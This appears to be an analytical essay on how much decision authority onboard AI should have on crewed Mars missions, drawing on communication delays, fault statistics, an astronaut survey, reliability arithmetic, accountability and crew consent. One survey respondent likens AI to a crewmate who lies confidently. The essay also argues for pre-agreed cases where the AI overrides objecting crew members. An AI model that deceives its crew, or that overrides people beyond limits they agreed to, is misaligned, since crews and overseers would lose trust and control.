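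The Sun also comes between Earth and Mars about every 26 months and disrupts radio signals. Each of the four missions would lose contact once, for about two to three weeks. Satellites orbiting Mars would lose contact at the same time, so they could not relay messages. A relay spacecraft far ahead of or behind Earth in its orbit could keep the link open but would add about five minutes to the signal delay each way. Planners know the dates years ahead, so they can at least avoid scheduling a landing during these periods.

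Wu, in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, gives a rough guide to how work moves from the ground to the crew as the round-trip delay grows:

| Round-trip delay | What the crew has to take over |
|---|---|
| About 1.5 seconds | Very little, because mission control keeps nearly full command |
| About 3 seconds | Piloting the spacecraft |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Complex work without live guidance, such as repairs or an ultrasound scan |
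| 1 to 5 minutes | Urgent decisions, such as whether to restart a critical system |
| About 10 minutes | Managing the whole spacecraft, including urgent faults of unknown cause |

The delay matters only in relation to the time available. Engineers usually diagnose a fault in several rounds, by guessing a cause, testing the guess and thinking again. If every round needs an exchange with Earth, the diagnosis takes

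n × (D + w)

where n is the number of rounds, D is the round-trip delay and w is the work in each round. Ten rounds with ten minutes of work each take 100 minutes near Earth and nine hours at Mars. A crew could wait nine hours for help with a water recycler, but not with a fast leak. Managers on Earth could still make a decision like the one about Starliner's return, which took weeks, unless the Sun was blocking the link.

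### How often would a crew need urgent help?

Between 2001 and 2019, the space station had 33 unexpected faults that needed urgent diagnosis, or about 1.7 a year. In *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022) put the rate at three to four a year early in the station's life. They also found that on 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on mission control experts to deal with a significant fault.

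The station's alarms sound much more often. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, counts 660 of the kind that require the crew or ground controllers to act immediately to prevent injury or damage, about 29 a year. Most presumably had a known cause and a written procedure for responding.

A three-year Mars mission would have about five urgent faults at the station's average rate, and nine to 12 at its early rate. Even at the average rate, the chance of having none is e^(−5.1), or about 0.6%, if faults occur independently. A Mars spacecraft would be smaller than the station and might have fewer faults, but it would also be new, and the station had faults more often when it was new.

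More than 80 specialists on the ground, with over 600 years of combined experience, deal with such faults on the station. They watch measurements that the crew usually cannot see. Wu reports that after Starliner's thrusters failed, Butch Wilmore praised controllers who knew their systems well enough to "come up with a plan on the fly". A crew at Mars would have received that plan too late.

Training cannot give four astronauts the expertise of 80 specialists. Wu reports that astronauts currently train for ten months for each month of a mission, so a three-year trip would require 30 years of training. Flight operations experts think a Mars crew should train for two years at most. NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* lists the possibility that a crew will be unable to cope with an unexpected critical fault. Buckland and colleagues report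 that the agency ranks this risk as high for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days.

According to Vera, NASA plans to automate as much on board as it safely can, use the crew to notice things and solve unfamiliar problems, and leave everything non-urgent to the ground. There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. Parisi and colleagues found no study in which people dealt with a system fault at the longest Mars communication delay. In a long Mars simulation that Karasinski (2025) reviewed, crews liked having more independence, but the independence and the delay were introduced together, so researchers could not separate their effects.

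### What AI does in spaceflight now

In December 2025, an AI model planned a drive on another planet for the first time. NASA's Perseverance rover followed a route of about 400 metres across Mars that the language model Claude had plotted, according to *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* by Anthropic, which makes Claude. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, reports that human route planners had no part in creating the route.

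Claude planned these drives for engineers on Earth and was not aboard the rover. The engineers made minor edits and tested the commands in a simulator before sending them, according to Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*. The AI did much of the planners' work, but they kept the authority to decide. This arrangement is at about level 4 or 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

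Other spacecraft act without waiting for approval. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, lists Mars rovers that avoid hazards, Starlink satellites that dodge other satellites and Falcon 9 boosters that land themselves. None of these vehicles carries people, and the software in each does one narrow job that engineers can test repeatedly.

AI has had a smaller role on the space station. Besides the water analyser trial, Frank describes software that switched on a rack of experiments after a single action by an operator. The software sent 59 commands and monitored 236 readings, doing the work of three flight controllers. CIMON, a floating assistant that IBM helped develop, arrived in 2018 and talked with the crew. Anderson notes that it relied on scripted responses and computers on the ground.

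Most tools for distant crews are still being tested on Earth. NASA and the software company Red Hat are testing a medical assistant that helps astronauts diagnose and treat illness without a link to Earth (Tarre, 2026, *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*). NASA and Google have tested a medical robot as a proof of concept (Dille, 2026, *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*). The fault-finding assistant Daphne-AT has been used in simulated missions but not in space. Robots that would do routine chores on the Moon are only a proposal (Carroll, 2026, *NASA Equips Astronauts, Industry with Robotic Intelligence*).

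No crewed spacecraft appears to carry a language model that can fly it, and the software that starts launch aborts only applies preset limits.

### What astronauts told Anderson

In June and July 2025, Anderson invited 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office to take an online survey. Of these 123 people, 27 began it and 25 finished. Seventeen of the 27 were analog astronauts, and eight were astronauts who had flown in space. Two-thirds were somewhat familiar with AI.

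None of them wanted AI to make decisions with full autonomy. Sixteen favoured collaboration between people and AI, and 14 favoured human decisions with AI as a tool, so some must have chosen both. Nearly all wanted an override available at all times. Most "somewhat" trusted AI in dangerous settings, few fully trusted it, and most were uncomfortable with AI making critical decisions without a person. All wanted to help develop and train any AI they would fly with.

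The survey then asked what AI should do in four situations: running life support and rationing food and water, making routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber while a backup worked, and responding to an air leak from a micrometeorite strike. Overall, respondents most often chose the role of an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision. They wanted more reliability as the danger grew, and in one situation 92% wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. Up to 84% wanted its decisions to be fully explainable. They accepted more risk of AI failure in scientific experiments than in life support, navigation or emergencies.

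Anderson put the margin of error at about ±17.6 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) × √((123 − 25) / (123 − 1)) ≈ 0.176

The last factor in the formula narrows the margin of error because the survey covered a fifth of a small group. But the formula assumes a random sample, and these people volunteered, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even a random sample of 27 people could include no supporters of full autonomy when nearly one in ten of the whole group supported it.

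None of the four situations involved launch, landing or debris. The group surveyed wanted people to supervise AI in general, but Anderson offers only arguments for reserving those three kinds of decision for humans.

The written comments varied more than the percentages. One respondent would be more comfortable with a system that could be "shown to beat human performance baselines" than with one that could explain every decision. Another would tolerate more AI failures when a person had time to catch them. A third compared AI to a crewmate who lies confidently, and thought NASA would remove such a person from the flight early in training.

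### How reliable is 99%?

An AI that makes the right decision 99% of the time would probably still make a mistake during a long mission. If each decision has a chance r of being correct and the decisions are independent, the chance that n decisions are all correct is rⁿ. For 100 decisions at 99%, that is about 37%.

| Reliability of each decision | Chance that 100 decisions are all right | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
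|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 99% | About 30,000 |

The last column uses 95% confidence. To show 99.9% reliability, engineers need enough trials that a less reliable system would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 3,000 trials. One failure raises the number to about 4,700.

At 1.7 urgent faults a year, the station would take more than 1,700 years to provide 3,000 real trials, so engineers would have to use simulations. These are useful evidence only if they represent what the crew will face. Vera notes that today's emergency procedures are "one failure deep", so simulations based on them would leave out the combinations of failures that are hardest to diagnose.

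The AI must also stay the same after the tests. Anderson expects it to keep learning during the mission, with periodic checks, while one respondent wanted it "frozen" so that the flight version would match the one on the ground. Freezing the AI is better for anything that can endanger the crew, because 3,000 successes by last year's version are weaker evidence of how this year's version will perform. Engineers on Earth could test an update on an identical copy and let the crew decide when to install it.

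Showing that an AI outperforms people requires far fewer trials than showing that it almost never fails. Suppose people handle 85% of simulated faults correctly and an AI handles 95%. About 140 trials of each would usually be enough to show that the AI is better. That result would justify using the AI where someone must act and no safer alternative exists, even though neither the AI nor the people would meet the 99% standard.

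### The case for giving AI more authority

The people an AI has to outperform change with distance from Earth. Near Earth, they are the crew and a large team of specialists on the ground. During an urgent fault at Mars, they might be two tired astronauts. McBrayer and colleagues describe a reference mission in which two of the four crew members spend 30 days on the surface while the other two stay in orbit. For one sample landing site, the orbiting pair could contact the surface directly only about a third of the time.

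An onboard AI could draw on the knowledge of every specialist in mission control and watch every reading day and night. Suppose it diagnosed 95% of urgent faults correctly, and the crew alone 80%. Over five faults, the chance of at least one wrong diagnosis would be 23% with the AI and 67% with the crew alone. Then a rule that people must always make the final diagnosis would make the crew less safe.

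The best reply is that the crew and the AI could work together. Vera writes that "humans and AI succeed and fail in different ways," so each may catch errors that the other misses. NASA wants the crew to supply observations and possible causes while the software analyses the data. This works only if the crew keep thinking for themselves, which automation bias makes difficult, and only if there is time to talk. When there isn't, as with a late debris warning, the AI should act first and then help the crew find the cause.

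### Reasons that weaken as AI improves

Arguments about what AI cannot do go out of date. Buckland and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI would not replace human creativity, critical thinking and problem-solving. They made this forecast before language models came into wide use, and it should not determine the design of a spacecraft that will fly in the 2030s. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, claims only that AI is not yet intelligent enough to keep travellers safe through the unknown.

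Anderson's appeals to intuition and unforeseen situations also weaken as AI gets better at unfamiliar problems. The argument that people notice things the sensors miss weakens too, if designers add cameras and the AI can interpret the images. Another objection would no longer apply if the AI guessed less often. But good results on general tests shouldn't be enough to dismiss any of these reasons, because engineers still have to test each new model on the spacecraft's own faults.

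Loss of skill becomes a bigger problem as AI improves, because the crew gets less practice. One respondent asked what would happen if a micrometeorite hit the AI's own computer and all its backups. Better AI doesn't make that less likely, so the crew would still need a way to keep the spacecraft running without the AI.

### Accountability

Anderson's dissertation opens with a line from a 1979 IBM training manual, which one respondent paraphrased. According to the manual, "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The premise is true in the ordinary sense, because nobody can usefully punish a computer or demand that it resign, and making it more intelligent would not change that.

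The conclusion does not follow for every decision. When a computer starts a launch abort, the people who approved its limits can answer for the result. But an AI that chooses its own methods may do something none of them could have foreseen. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.

Adding a human approval step can make accountability worse. If an astronaut has 20 seconds to approve an AI's diagnosis and no way to check it, the astronaut takes the blame if it is wrong, without having had real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

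NASA should therefore name an official for each decision it hands to an AI, who approves the limits before launch and answers for them afterwards. Investigators will also need a record of what the AI did. One respondent suggested that the AI give a short explanation during an emergency and write a detailed one when it has time. The later account could be wrong about the AI's reasons, so the record should also include the sensor data and every command.

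### Consent to risk

Another respondent wrote that the human crew "are at risk" and should therefore control every system on board, including the AI. This reason does not depend on who is more competent. A surgeon knows more than a patient about an operation, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Even if an AI could predict the dangers of two routes perfectly, the crew would still have a claim to choose between them, especially where people disagree about how to weigh those dangers.

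People can consent to automated actions in advance, without approving each one as it happens. Astronauts already accept that software may abort a launch without asking them, and they could agree that an AI may seal a leaking module once everyone is out. They might even want it to override them in some conditions. A crew breathing too much carbon dioxide can become confused, so its members could agree before launch that the AI will switch on the backup scrubber if the level passes a set limit, even if someone on board objects.

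Such an agreement counts only if the crew know what the AI may do, how often it failed in tests and what would happen if they refused. An astronaut who would lose a place on the mission by objecting is under pressure to agree. A major update during the flight would change the system the crew had agreed to, which is another reason to let them decide when to install the update.

Distance makes this agreement more important. When Fincke fell ill on the station, NASA brought all four members of Crew-11 home within about a week. A crew at Mars could not leave so easily, since Vera puts the journey back at about a year. They could limit the AI's authority but not get away from it, and if one person switched it off, the rest could be in danger. Before launch, the crew should agree on who may restrict the AI's authority and how many of them must consent.
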